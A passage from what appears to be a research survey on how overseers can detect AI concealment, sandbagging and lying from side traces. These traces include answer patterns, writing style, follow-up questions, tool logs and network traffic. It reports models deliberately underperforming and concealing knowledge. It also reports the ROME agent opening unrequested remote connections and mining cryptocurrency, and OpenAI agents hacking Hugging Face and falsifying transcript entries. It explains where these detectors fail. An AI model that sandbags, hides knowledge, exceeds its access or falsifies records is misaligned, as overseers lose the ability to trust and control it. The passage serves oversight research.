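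In one example, the model wrote to a performance review committee to explain changes in the user's productivity. The email mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, so even a judge looking for explicit statements could tell that this memory was in the context. The context also included a memory about two books on adoption, which the email never discussed, but the classifier correctly detected it. This single success is weak evidence because the classifier has a high false-positive rate. Training and testing also used the same profile, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work for another user.

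The classifier had to learn how one model writes, but a reader with ordinary knowledge can sometimes infer a fact without training. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five newer models acting as personal assistants for ten invented users. Each assistant had records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial trouble, and replied to a routine message about travel, meals or scheduling. A separate model then guessed the fact from the message and the reply. The researchers counted leaks only in tasks that the assistant could complete without using the fact.

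The assistants often revealed the fact by accommodating the user's needs. An assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes might ask for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The table shows results for assistants instructed to protect privacy. Huang and colleagues subtracted the rate at which the reader named the same fact when the replies were written without the sensitive records, so the last column excludes lucky guesses and clues from the rest of the profile.

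| Assistant | Named the fact in a reply | Reader's first guess was right, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% |

Suppression is an unlikely cause here. Fairoze and colleagues note that it requires an instruction designating a particular value, because a general request for discretion gives the model nothing specific to avoid. The assistants in Huang and colleagues' test leaked because they used the fact, whereas the models with secret numbers leaked because they avoided one. An overseer would have to look for both telling details and gaps to catch both kinds of trace.

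The rates in the table also depend on how many replies the reader sees. Huang and colleagues generated five replies to each message and counted a leak if any of the five revealed the fact, so someone who receives a single reply would learn the fact less often.

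## Telling feigned ignorance from real inability in patterns of answers

A model that pretends it can't answer a multiple-choice question may pick the same wrong option as a model that really can't, so an overseer can learn very little from one answer. A long series is more informative, because a model can't consistently avoid the right answers without knowing which ones they are. Psychologists have long used this principle to test people they suspect of feigning deafness or memory loss.

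In a forced-choice test for a suspect who claims to have forgotten a crime, each question has one right and one wrong answer, and the suspect must guess if necessary. Someone with no memory of the crime should get about half the questions right, so a suspect who gets far fewer right probably recognizes the right answers and is avoiding them.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

Suppose someone gets only 30 of 100 two-choice questions right. The probability that a guesser gets $k$ or fewer right out of $n$ is

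$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

where $p$ is the chance of guessing one question correctly. For $n = 100$, $k = 30$ and $p = 1/2$, this comes to about 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000. With the customary threshold of 5%, a score of 41 or lower would count as below chance.

The sum has to include the probabilities of the observed score and every lower score. In *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020) instead compare the probability of the exact score with 5%. By that rule, 45 right answers out of 100 would count as below chance, although guessers score 45 or lower 18% of the time.

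A murder case shows a different mistake. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes a man who said he could not remember stabbing his girlfriend. Investigators had reconstructed the killing from physical evidence without telling him or his lawyer the details, so only the killer and the police should have known them. Ten forensic psychologists tried out 25 two-option questions, and five questions were dropped because one option looked more plausible than the other. The man answered 14 of the remaining 20 wrongly.

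A guesser would do that badly 5.8% of the time. Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine, but 5.8% is the chance that someone with genuine amnesia would score that low. If half of such claims were genuine and a third of feigners scored that low, the chance that this man's amnesia was genuine would be about 15%. The psychologists also had other evidence against him, including a high score on a questionnaire about improbable symptoms.

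A score far below chance is strong evidence that the answers are connected to the truth, but deceit is not the only possible cause. Steffens and colleagues point out that the listener, the examiner or the equipment may have made a systematic error. In a test of a model, a faulty answer key could have the same effect. Questions whose wrong answers are common misconceptions could too, because a model that believed the misconceptions would score below chance while answering honestly.

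### Why a chance-level score clears nobody

Real ignorance should produce a score at chance, but a person who knows the answers can aim for the same score. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that about 40% of people told to feign ignorance in earlier studies avoided the right answers, while 45% to 50% deliberately mixed right and wrong ones.

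As a result, the test misses most feigners. In *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment* (Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues, 2024), 277 students pretended not to attend their own college. The researchers kept 46 of 115 questions, removing those on which outsiders clearly favored one option and those that too few students could answer. They counted a score of 16 or lower as a sign of lying. Guessers score that low about 3% of the time, and 31% of the students did. In seven earlier studies of feigned ignorance about an event, the share caught ranged from 27% to 59%.

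If half of the people taking this test were lying, about 41% of those who passed would still be liars, so a pass should lower an overseer's suspicion only slightly.

The order of the answers may reveal some of the liars the score misses. When people try to imitate guessing, they tend to switch between right and wrong answers too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Ashkenazi and colleagues counted runs (unbroken sequences of right or wrong answers) and flagged anyone with fewer than 18 or more than 28. This raised the share of liars caught from 31% to 41%. But about 10% of guessers would also fall outside that range, so the check would raise the false-positive rate from about 3% to about 13%.

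Orthey and colleagues got a clearer result with a longer test. They asked people to feign red-green color blindness over 100 trials and analyzed the 73 who said they had mixed their answers on purpose. In the standard version, the total score did not distinguish these people from simulated guessers. The number of switches did somewhat better, ranking a feigner as more suspicious than a guesser 69% of the time.

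Feigners may also misjudge how someone with a real impairment would respond to harder questions. Orthey and colleagues cite a test in which honest people's scores gradually declined as the questions got harder, while feigners did worse than chance on the easy questions and approached chance on the hard ones. In another case, a patient had to recognize a five-digit number after 5, 10 or 15 seconds. A five-year-old scored above chance at all three delays. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after the longer delays, when the task looked harder but wasn't. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, found a similar pattern among 1,032 people examined for alleged brain injuries, toxic exposure or chronic pain. On two tests, the sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores than the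 sections that seemed easier.

These patterns come from human misconceptions about randomness and impairment, which a model may not share. An overseer has to find out separately what a model does when it tries to look less able.

### What small models do when told to underperform

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, gave three small models 2,000 questions, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, labeled A to J, so a guesser would get 10% right on average. This leaves less room to score below chance than a two-choice test does. A guesser would get none of 20 questions right 12% of the time, so the test needs many questions.

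The main instruction was to underperform deliberately, as if the model were much weaker. For comparison, the models also answered normally and under a warning that the test was high-stakes and closely watched. Other instructions were to answer as a struggling student, to contradict the consensus, or to pick the option least likely to be correct. The ranges in the table cover the four subjects.

| Model | Answering normally | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely option |
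|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.4%–57.6% | 15.6%–41.8% | 10.8%–34.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.0%–63.2% | 26.8%–61.6% | 2.4%–12.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.7%–62.6% | 22.4%–60.4% | 3.0%–8.4% |

No model scored below chance in any subject when told to underperform. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before to at least 61% of the questions in every subject. But both could avoid right answers when told to pick the least likely option. Phi then scored below 10% in all four subjects, and Qwen did in three. Testing for below-chance scores can therefore work on a model that avoids right answers, but a model told to do badly may not avoid them.

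Llama did get worse, but it did so by favoring certain letters. It chose E for 31.8% of the questions and F for 26.1%, regardless of which answer was right. In physics, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points on questions where E was right and fell by 22.7 points where A was right.

Cacioli summarized this shift with normalized entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its answers over the ten letters. It is 1 if the model uses all ten equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. Llama's normalized entropy fell from 0.977 when it answered normally to 0.793 when told to underperform. This measure doesn't depend on how many answers are right, so it could be useful when a model defeats accuracy-based checks by imitating a weaker model's scores, as happened in an auditing game run by the UK AI Security Institute.

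### Was the model choosing letters or answers?

The ten options had always appeared in the same order, so Llama might have been choosing particular wrong answers that happened to be at E and F. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by rotating each list by one to nine places rather than shuffling it completely. Every option got a new letter but kept the same neighbors, except where the list wrapped from J to A.

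The three models answered the same 2,000 questions normally and when told to underperform, with the options in the original and the rotated order. Only Llama changed enough under the instruction to qualify for the main test. Cacioli had decided in advance that Llama would count as choosing by position only if it chose the same letter before and after rotation more than half the time. It did so for 37.3% of the questions, chose the same option under its new letter for 19.7%, and did neither for 43.0%, so the planned test was inconclusive.

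The overall pattern, however, barely changed. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time with the original order and 49.9% with the rotated one. Cacioli compared the two sets of letter frequencies using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence between the two orders was 0.027, compared with 0.386 between normal answering and underperforming. With rotated options, Llama was right 72.1% of the time when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

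The content of the options still mattered. If Llama had picked letters at random with these frequencies, it would have chosen the same option after it moved to a new letter only about 8% of the time, well below the observed 19.7%. Llama seems to have strongly favored some letters, but the content of the options sometimes overrode this.

The controls support this interpretation. Rotating the options did not significantly change any model's accuracy when it answered normally, so the rotation did not cause the shift. Qwen, which again did not follow the instruction to underperform, also kept spreading its answers evenly. But the size of the effect varied between studies. When told to underperform, Llama had an entropy of 0.681 with the original order, compared with 0.793 in the earlier study, which used the same model and questions.

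### Can answer positions separate pretending from confusion?

A model might also favor one letter because it really cannot handle the questions. A third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), has some evidence on this. Cacioli gave Llama-3-8B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B six instructions that would lower their scores. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

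| Instruction | Right answers | Normalized entropy | Share at the most-used letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 38.4% | 0.971 | 14.4% |
| Vague instruction | 29.9% | 0.922 | 23.2% |
| Underperform deliberately | 21.7% | 0.696 | 49.6% |
| Imitate a less capable model | 14.2% | 0.530 | 53.3% |
| Invert answers directly | 13.5% | 0.859 | 32.7% |
| Work out the right answer, then avoid it | 9.9% | 0.006 | 99.9% |
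| Pick the least likely option | 16.9% | 0.803 | 35.5% |

When Llama-3-8B was told to work out the right answer and then avoid it, it chose option I almost every time. It scored 9.9%, the same as always choosing one letter, although this instruction would seem the most likely to push a score below chance. The model also always chose I when the prompt only asked for a letter, with no question or options. The instruction may have been too complicated for it, and an overseer would have been wrong to take this pattern as a sign of skillful concealment.

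Cacioli flagged a set of answers if its entropy was below 0.90 and more than 40% of the answers were the same letter. This rule caught 7 of the 12 combinations of model and instruction. It missed the vague instruction in both models, even though that instruction lowered accuracy by more than eight percentage points.

To test for false alarms, Cacioli asked the models to pick any option, or to answer a nonsense question with real options. The rule flagged none of these four runs, although the lowest entropy was 0.907, just above the threshold. When the prompt contained no question or options, each model picked the same letter every time. The false-positive rate for honest but weak models is therefore still unknown.

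A model that favors certain letters may still be reading the questions. When told to underperform, both Llama models were still more likely to get a question right if they had answered it correctly before. This comparison can show that some ability remains, but it requires honest answers, which a model that always conceals its ability would not provide.

All three studies gave small models explicit instructions, and in the main tests the models always gave their most probable answer. Cacioli suggests that more capable models might choose wrong answers by their content, in which case their answers would not shift towards particular letters.

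### Looking for concealment in unrelated stories

The tests so far require the overseer to ask about the right subject. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tried to detect concealment without knowing the subject, by reading short stories unrelated to it. They made Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-12B hide what they knew about athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy unless the user gave a password.

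In gradient-based concealment, further training changed the model's weights so that it withheld the hidden knowledge, for example by saying it didn't know the answer. In prompted concealment, the model was instructed to refuse or change the subject, not specifically to feign ignorance. A small language model then learned to classify stories as written by an honest or a concealing model.

For gradient-based concealment, the classifier was more than 95% accurate even when it had trained only on other models hiding other subjects. Random guessing would give 50%. For prompted concealment, it reached at most 73% when it had trained on stories from the same model, and it usually failed on new models and subjects.

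The high score may reflect damage from training more than secrecy. Stories from the retrained models were less fluent and more repetitive, averaging 228 different three-word sequences, compared with 314 for prompted concealment. The honest examples came from the original models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier would also flag a model retrained for a harmless purpose.

Ten computer science graduate students tried the same task with Llama3-8B, after seeing labeled examples. They were right 70% of the time for one type of gradient-based concealment and 64% for prompted concealment. But they often disagreed, scoring 21.5 and 3.4 respectively on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Each student judged only ten examples of each kind, so these accuracy figures are rough.

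The classifier failed to detect prompted concealment in larger models. For Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it gave every story the same label, although it had trained on stories from the model it was judging. A larger classifier did no better. In a separate test of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, prompted concealment became harder to detect as the models grew, while one type of gradient-based concealment remained easy to detect at every size.

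Ashok and colleagues suggest judging a model by a classifier's majority verdict on many stories. That could help if the classifier's errors were independent, but not if it gives every story the same label. An overseer who sees only a large model's ordinary writing currently has no tested way to detect this kind of concealment, though another method might still find a trace. Other tests examine the model's internals, but they require access to its weights.

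### Asking unrelated questions after a lie

An earlier method seemed more promising. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer factual questions truthfully or falsely, then asked it 48 fixed yes/no questions. Some were about lying, some were factual and some had no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They asked each question separately, starting from the original conversation, so that one answer could not influence the next. They then used a simple statistical model to estimate from the 48 answers whether the original statement had been a lie.

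This detector almost perfectly separated lies from truthful answers on new questions and topics, and it often worked on other models without retraining. In role-play scenarios where the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to, the detector ranked a lie above a truthful statement 76% of the time. When the model agreed with a wrong answer suggested by a user, the rate was 42%, which is worse than chance. Some settings also needed a different threshold, and finding it requires examples whose truth the overseer already knows.

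The detector seems to have responded to the model's tendency to keep lying, since its estimates closely tracked the probability that the model would lie in its next answers. It could therefore flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet done so, and miss one that had lied once but would then be truthful.

Ashok and colleagues tried the method on their concealing models in 2026. They trained the detector on several models and tested it on one left out of the training. The detector flagged the ordinary Llama3-70B, which was hiding nothing. This is a different use of the method, because the models had not lied before the questions began. An overseer who doesn't know the hidden subject would also have to use the method without a prior lie.

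*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) retested a version closer to the original purpose. This detector used the probabilities that a model assigned to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions, and was trained separately for each model. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, it was better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models. Ashok and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, but they looked for concealment in stories that contained no lie.

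The method failed on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues made 13 such models, including some that did badly on math questions in English but answered normally in other languages. Median balanced accuracy was 0.50, the level of chance, compared with 0.85 for lies told on instruction. Training may not be the only reason, because the unrelated questions also worked little better than chance when the researchers used a prompt instead of training to make models conceal a belief about the user's gender.

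A separate model that read the trained models' reasoning reached 0.82. However, the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, an advantage that an overseer could not count on.

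## Reading actions, network traffic and use of computing power

The traces described so far come from how a model produces its answers. An agent that acts also affects other systems, which keep records that the agent does not write. Suppose an agent preparing a market report also downloads a competitor's customer list and leaves this out of its summary. The software that carries out the agent's commands can log the download as a tool call, which is a model's request to run a program or use a service. The agent's machine has to look up the site's address, and a firewall can record the connection. The download also adds to network traffic and the cloud provider's bill.

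Each of these records covers only part of what happened. A firewall entry typically gives the time, the address and the amount of data, but not the purpose. A tool-call log gives the exact command, but only if the command passes through the logging software. A bill usually covers hours or days of use, so an unusual total does not identify the action that caused it. An overseer therefore often needs several records of the same event.

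### The ROME case

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found in this way that its agent had taken unrequested actions. The agent, ROME, is an open model for programming and other computer tasks. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes training ROME by reinforcement learning. In each training episode, the agent runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain its actions, and receives a score at the end. The sandbox software limits network access and keeps central logs.

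Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations coming from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital currency by doing calculations. The team had seen no warning in the measurements it used to follow the training.

The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident, possibly caused by a wrong setting for outgoing traffic or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its system records and the logs of the training episodes. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team found in the model's logs that the agent itself had started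 the tool calls and code that led to the traffic.

The agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have weakened the team's control over the machine. It also used graphics processors intended for training to mine cryptocurrency. The task prompts did not ask for either action, and the tasks did not require them.

The match in timing alone would be weak evidence. The sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once, so an alert might coincide with some episode by chance. If code-running episodes were under way on a server 90% of the time, ten unrelated alerts would all fall within one about 35% of the time. If they were under way only 10% of the time, this would happen about once in ten billion times. The paper's account of the incident does not give the real proportion. The logged commands are stronger evidence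 because they directly connect the agent's actions to the traffic. The team used the timing to find which logs to read.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Traffic from the training servers broke security policy | Firewall alerts |
| The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent ran code | Alert times compared with system and training records |
| The agent started the actions behind the traffic | Tool calls and code in the model's logs |
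| The tasks did not ask for these actions | Task prompts |
| The actions were "instrumental side effects" of training | The team's interpretation |

The last row is about the agent's aims, and the evidence for it is much weaker. An instrumental action is a means to some other end, but the team does not identify an end that the mining or the connection served. The agent might have been acquiring resources for later use, reproducing commands from its training data, or trying them as part of the exploration that reinforcement learning encourages. All three could leave the same commands in the logs. The account of the incident quotes none of the agent's reasoning and gives no count of the episodes affected, so a reader cannot judge between these explanations.

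The paper also does not state whether the agent had to report its actions or whether it hid them. The case shows that outside records can expose actions nobody requested, but it is not evidence that the agent deliberately concealed them.

The team noticed the mining through network traffic rather than its use of computing power, and the paper mentions the added cost only as a consequence. Processor load might have been hard to interpret anyway, because demand in the team's training system rises and falls. It peaks just after each update of the model's weights, when many episodes start together, then drops until only a few slow episodes remain. The system can move processors to other work as demand drops. An overseer looking for unexplained load would need a baseline that follows this cycle, because a fixed threshold might detect only the start of each round.

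### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

Security monitoring also provided an early clue in July 2026, after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an internal monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related requests between programs. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

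Two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on two sets of records. The first, with more than 70,000 messages and files, was a copy of part of a shared software store, which the agents had used as an unauthorized message board. The second consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and unedited reasoning.

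By combining the two, the investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so worked out which agents had assigned tasks, shared findings and joined the attack. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they had captured a bit over 90% of that activity.

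The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate the order of events. METR tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Unlike the ROME paper, the report quotes the agents' reasoning, which gave the investigators some evidence about motives. The agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. A list of connections to Hugging Face might have looked much the same either way. The evidence about motives depends on the written reasoning being accurate, although the agents showed no interest in falsifying it.

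The agents did falsify other parts of the record, with at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, containing false entries for some actions. The false entries METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Agents might also have changed the message board, since they had obtained administrator rights over the system by July 19 and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR considered it unlikely that they had materially altered the messages.

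Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had run on the same model. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR expects that other errors remain. Even a nearly complete record can lead to a wrong account if nobody can check how the analysis agents summarized it.

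### Inferring a request from the sites an agent visits

An observer who sees only network traffic cannot read the agent's commands or reasoning. Most research on this situation is about privacy, with an eavesdropper as the observer and an agent that is doing what its user asked. In these studies, the eavesdropper recovers the user's request, facts about the user, or the identity of the agent or model. The experiments did not test whether traffic can reveal an aim that the agent conceals.

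*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that search the web and write a report. If such an agent runs on the user's own machine, an internet provider can usually see the domain of each site it contacts, but not which page it visits or what the page contains. The provider can also see the order, timing and size of the transfers. The paper assumes that the user has not hidden the domains with a service such as a virtual private network.

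The agent GPT Researcher visited an average of 65 to 78 domains per query on each of three sets of questions. Another agent, AutoGen, averaged 144, but its traffic included more advertising and tracking sites.

To recover a prompt, Jeong and colleagues showed GPT-4o five example prompts with the domains each had led to, then gave it a new list of domains and asked for the prompt. GPT-4 scored each guess against the original from 0 to 1. The guesses scored 0.770 for having the same purpose and 0.735 for needing the same type of source. The paper bases its claim to recover over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in prompts on these scores.

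The scores are averages over 20 test prompts, and a guess earns credit if it would send an agent to similar sites, so the method did not necessarily recover 73% of the prompts. For example, "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" would count as a successful reconstruction of a request to compare digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain. The score for matching the specific subject was only 0.520. Results also varied with the questions and the agent. The first two scores were 0.585 and 0.615 on another set of questions, and 0.565 and 0.625 for AutoGen.

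This method needed little preparation, unlike the decoders for secret numbers. GPT-4o still scored 0.665 for purpose and 0.630 for type of source without any examples, presumably because its training data included information about what many of the sites were for.

The next table shows what happened when the observer could see only some of the domains.

| Share of domains visible | Same purpose | Same type of source | Same subject |
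|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 |
| 60% | 0.765 | 0.730 | 0.520 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.515 |
| 20% | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.475 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 |
| 5% | 0.530 | 0.455 | 0.335 |
| 2% | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.275 |

Losing 60% of the domains made little difference, probably because an agent visits many sites on the same subject and any of them can reveal it. In the bottom row, 2% of 70 domains is only one or two sites, yet the guesses still scored 0.345 and 0.410 on the first two measures. One site may be enough to suggest the subject, or the rating may score loosely related guesses too highly. Either way, a score of 0.4 in any row does not mean that the observer has learned 40% of the prompt.

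Adding full page addresses raised the scores to 0.810 for purpose and 0.805 for type of source, while adding visit times did not consistently help. Encryption normally hides full page addresses from a network operator, but an overseer who runs the agent's software can often log them.

### Inferring facts about the user

Jeong and colleagues also tried to infer facts about users from a week of queries. They invented people with 32 traits each and wrote prompts around five of each person's traits. A language model then estimated all 32 traits from the domains the agent had visited. For the most exposed person, 19 estimates scored above 0.7 for similarity to the truth. Usually, 12 to 14 estimates scored that high after seven sessions, and 6 to 10 did after three.

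The most accurate estimates were for health insurance (0.98), veteran status (0.90) and employment status (0.88). Some of this accuracy may not come from the traffic. Most adults are not veterans, so guessing "not a veteran" for everyone would usually be right. Traits that the researchers deliberately built into the prompts were also easier to infer than other traits. Real users might mention fewer traits, or mention them less clearly.

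The researchers' defenses, which added misleading activity or avoided distinctive sites, reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average. That figure matches the average fall in six similarity scores under the strongest version of one defense. One of the six fell by 58%, and the other five fell by 20% to 27%. For the inferred traits, the same type of defense lowered the median score for occupational facts by 24% but had no effect on the score for behavioral ones.

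### Inferring a topic or an activity from encrypted packets

The method from *Whisper Leak*, described earlier, works even when every request goes to the same address. *Whisper Leak* tested it by sending 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. It trained classifiers to recognize the money-laundering questions from the encrypted replies. For 17 models, it projected that if one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering, a strict classifier could find 5% to 20% of these conversations without false alarms.

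The experiment was too small to establish that. Even if a classifier flagged none of the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900, using the usual 95% limit. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce about 2.6 false flags, compared with 0.2 correct ones, so only 7% of the flags would be right. The classifiers may be far better than this, but an observer looking for something so rare would need a much larger baseline to know.

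Packets can also indicate what type of activity an agent is performing. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted traffic between users and online agents. When an agent generated an image, for example, the traffic began with a text description, paused, and ended with a large burst of data. A conversation without tools produced a much steadier flow.

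Zhang and colleagues divided each recording into short, equal periods and counted the packets and the amount of data in each. A neural network trained on these counts was 94.1% accurate at identifying which of five types of behavior an agent was carrying out. It was 86.7% accurate at identifying which of 50 agents was in use, provided the agent was one of the 50. The researchers had written prompts to trigger each agent's main function, because agents often leave a less distinctive pattern when people use them for something else. Accuracy may therefore be lower in everyday use.

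The result for types of behavior comes closest of these to what an overseer would want, because it concerns what the agent did. But a web search may produce the same pattern of packets whether or not the user requested it. To notice anything wrong, an overseer would have to compare the activity with the task, and the study did not include this comparison.

The researchers instead inferred a person's occupation from the mix of agents that person uses. They made three guesses among 12 occupational groups, which would be right 25% of the time by chance. Their guesses were right for 73.9% of simulated users in jobs where language models are most relevant, and for 58.9% across all jobs. For 49 real participants, they guessed from stated preferences among agents and were right 69.1% of the time.

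### Identifying a model from its clicks

A website can observe an agent more closely than a network operator can, because it can record what happens on the page. In *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026), 14 models answered questions using Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon. A small program on each page recorded clicks, scrolling and key presses, with the time of each. The researchers trained a classifier to identify the model from these records alone.

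The best result was an F1 score of 96.1%, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of questions. The worst was 45.4%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one set of shopping tasks, well above the roughly 7% expected by chance. The classifier needed fairly long sessions to work well. Its average score was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete sessions.

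Timing was the most informative feature, unlike in Jeong and colleagues' results for website visits. The classifier relied mainly on how long a model waited before its first action, the average time between clicks and how much that time varied. Random delays made a classifier trained on normal sessions much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy, because it then used other features, such as where the model clicked.

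These patterns depend on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model a view of the page and carries out its clicks. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier with one harness and tested it with another, its accuracy fell to nearly chance. Training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A baseline collected with one harness may therefore be useless after a software update, even if the model is the same. The researchers did not vary the processor type or server location, either of which could also change the timing.

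A website may also encounter a model that its classifier was not trained on. When shown one session by a new model and one by a model from its training data, the classifier could tell which was new more than 60% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best with GPT-5.4, at 84% on one set of questions. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data. When it was left out, the classifier scored below 50% on three of the four sets of tasks, tending to mistake it for a model it had been trained on.

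## Testing the inference against an agent that adapts

An overseer can infer nothing from a trace that has the same distribution whatever the agent withholds. If $P(t \mid s) = P(t)$ for every reading $t$ and every possible secret $s$, then every likelihood ratio is 1. A better decoder doesn't help, and neither does collecting more readings, because the product of their likelihood ratios is still 1.

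The condition has to hold for everything the overseer sees, taken together. Suppose half of an agent's replies are long and half are slow, whatever the value of a secret digit. If the long replies are the slow ones when the digit is 0 and the short replies are the slow ones when it is 1, the overseer can't infer the digit from length or time alone, but can infer it from both together. An agent that disguises each trace separately may therefore still reveal the secret to an overseer who compares them.

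Few real traces reach the limit exactly. For a yes/no question, the distance from it is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left| P(t \mid \text{yes}) - P(t \mid \text{no}) \right|$$

which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. No detector that uses a single reading can have a true-positive rate that exceeds its false-positive rate by more than $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and both answers are equally probable beforehand, the best possible guess is right 50.5% of the time. With $k$ independent readings the distance is at most $k\delta$, so 20 readings would raise this to 60% at most. The memory classifier described earlier had an advantage of 0.319, so the texts it read must have differed by at least about that much on average, depending on whether the memory was in the context.

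### What it costs to remove a trace

Programmers who protect cryptographic keys try to approach this limit in several ways, including constant-time code, which takes the same steps, in the same time, whatever the secret is. A constant-time password check compares every character before it reports a mismatch, so a guess that begins correctly takes no longer to fail than one that doesn't. A constant-time version of the exponentiation that Kocher timed would multiply at every binary digit of the secret and discard the result where the digit is 0. If half the digits are 1, a secret of $w$ digits then takes $2w$ operations instead of about $1.5w$, which is a third more work. The programmer also has to ensure that each multiplication takes the same time and that the compiler doesn't remove the extra multiplications to speed up the program. Even then, the chip's power use may depend on the key.

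Padding adds filler until all outputs have the same size or take the same time. Suppose nine replies in ten take 5 seconds and the tenth takes 60. Padding every reply to 60 seconds raises the average wait from 10.5 seconds to 60, almost six times as long. Padding to a few standard sizes instead adds less filler. If replies have up to 1,024 tokens and the system rounds each length up to the next power of two, only 11 lengths remain. The length can then reveal at most 3.5 bits per reply instead of 10, and no reply doubles in length. The leak can still add up over many replies.

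Added noise makes the difference harder to detect but doesn't remove it. Suppose a secret raises the average response time by 10 milliseconds, and response times have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. An observer who knows the normal average needs about 225 readings before the gap is three times the standard error. If the system adds a random delay with a standard deviation of 500 milliseconds, the observer needs about 22,700. A delay chosen uniformly between 0 and 1.7 seconds would have roughly this effect, and would slow the average reply by 0.85 seconds. An eavesdropper can often wait for thousands of readings, but an overseer with one suspicious report can't get more unless the agent repeats the behavior when rerun.

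Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a defense for a language model would have to make the whole distribution of outputs nearly independent of the protected value. If there are few possible values, they suggest training the model to mention the secret value as often as any other. They don't know how to do this for secrets in ordinary language, and they did not test whether randomly changing the output or making all replies the same length would defeat their decoders.

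Some facts can't be hidden this way without making the agent less useful. If an assistant arranges a hotel stay around a user's diabetes, what it writes must differ from what it would have written for someone without diabetes. An ability is easier to conceal, because the model only has to answer as a weaker model would and loses only the performance it is hiding.

### Instructions, strategy and training

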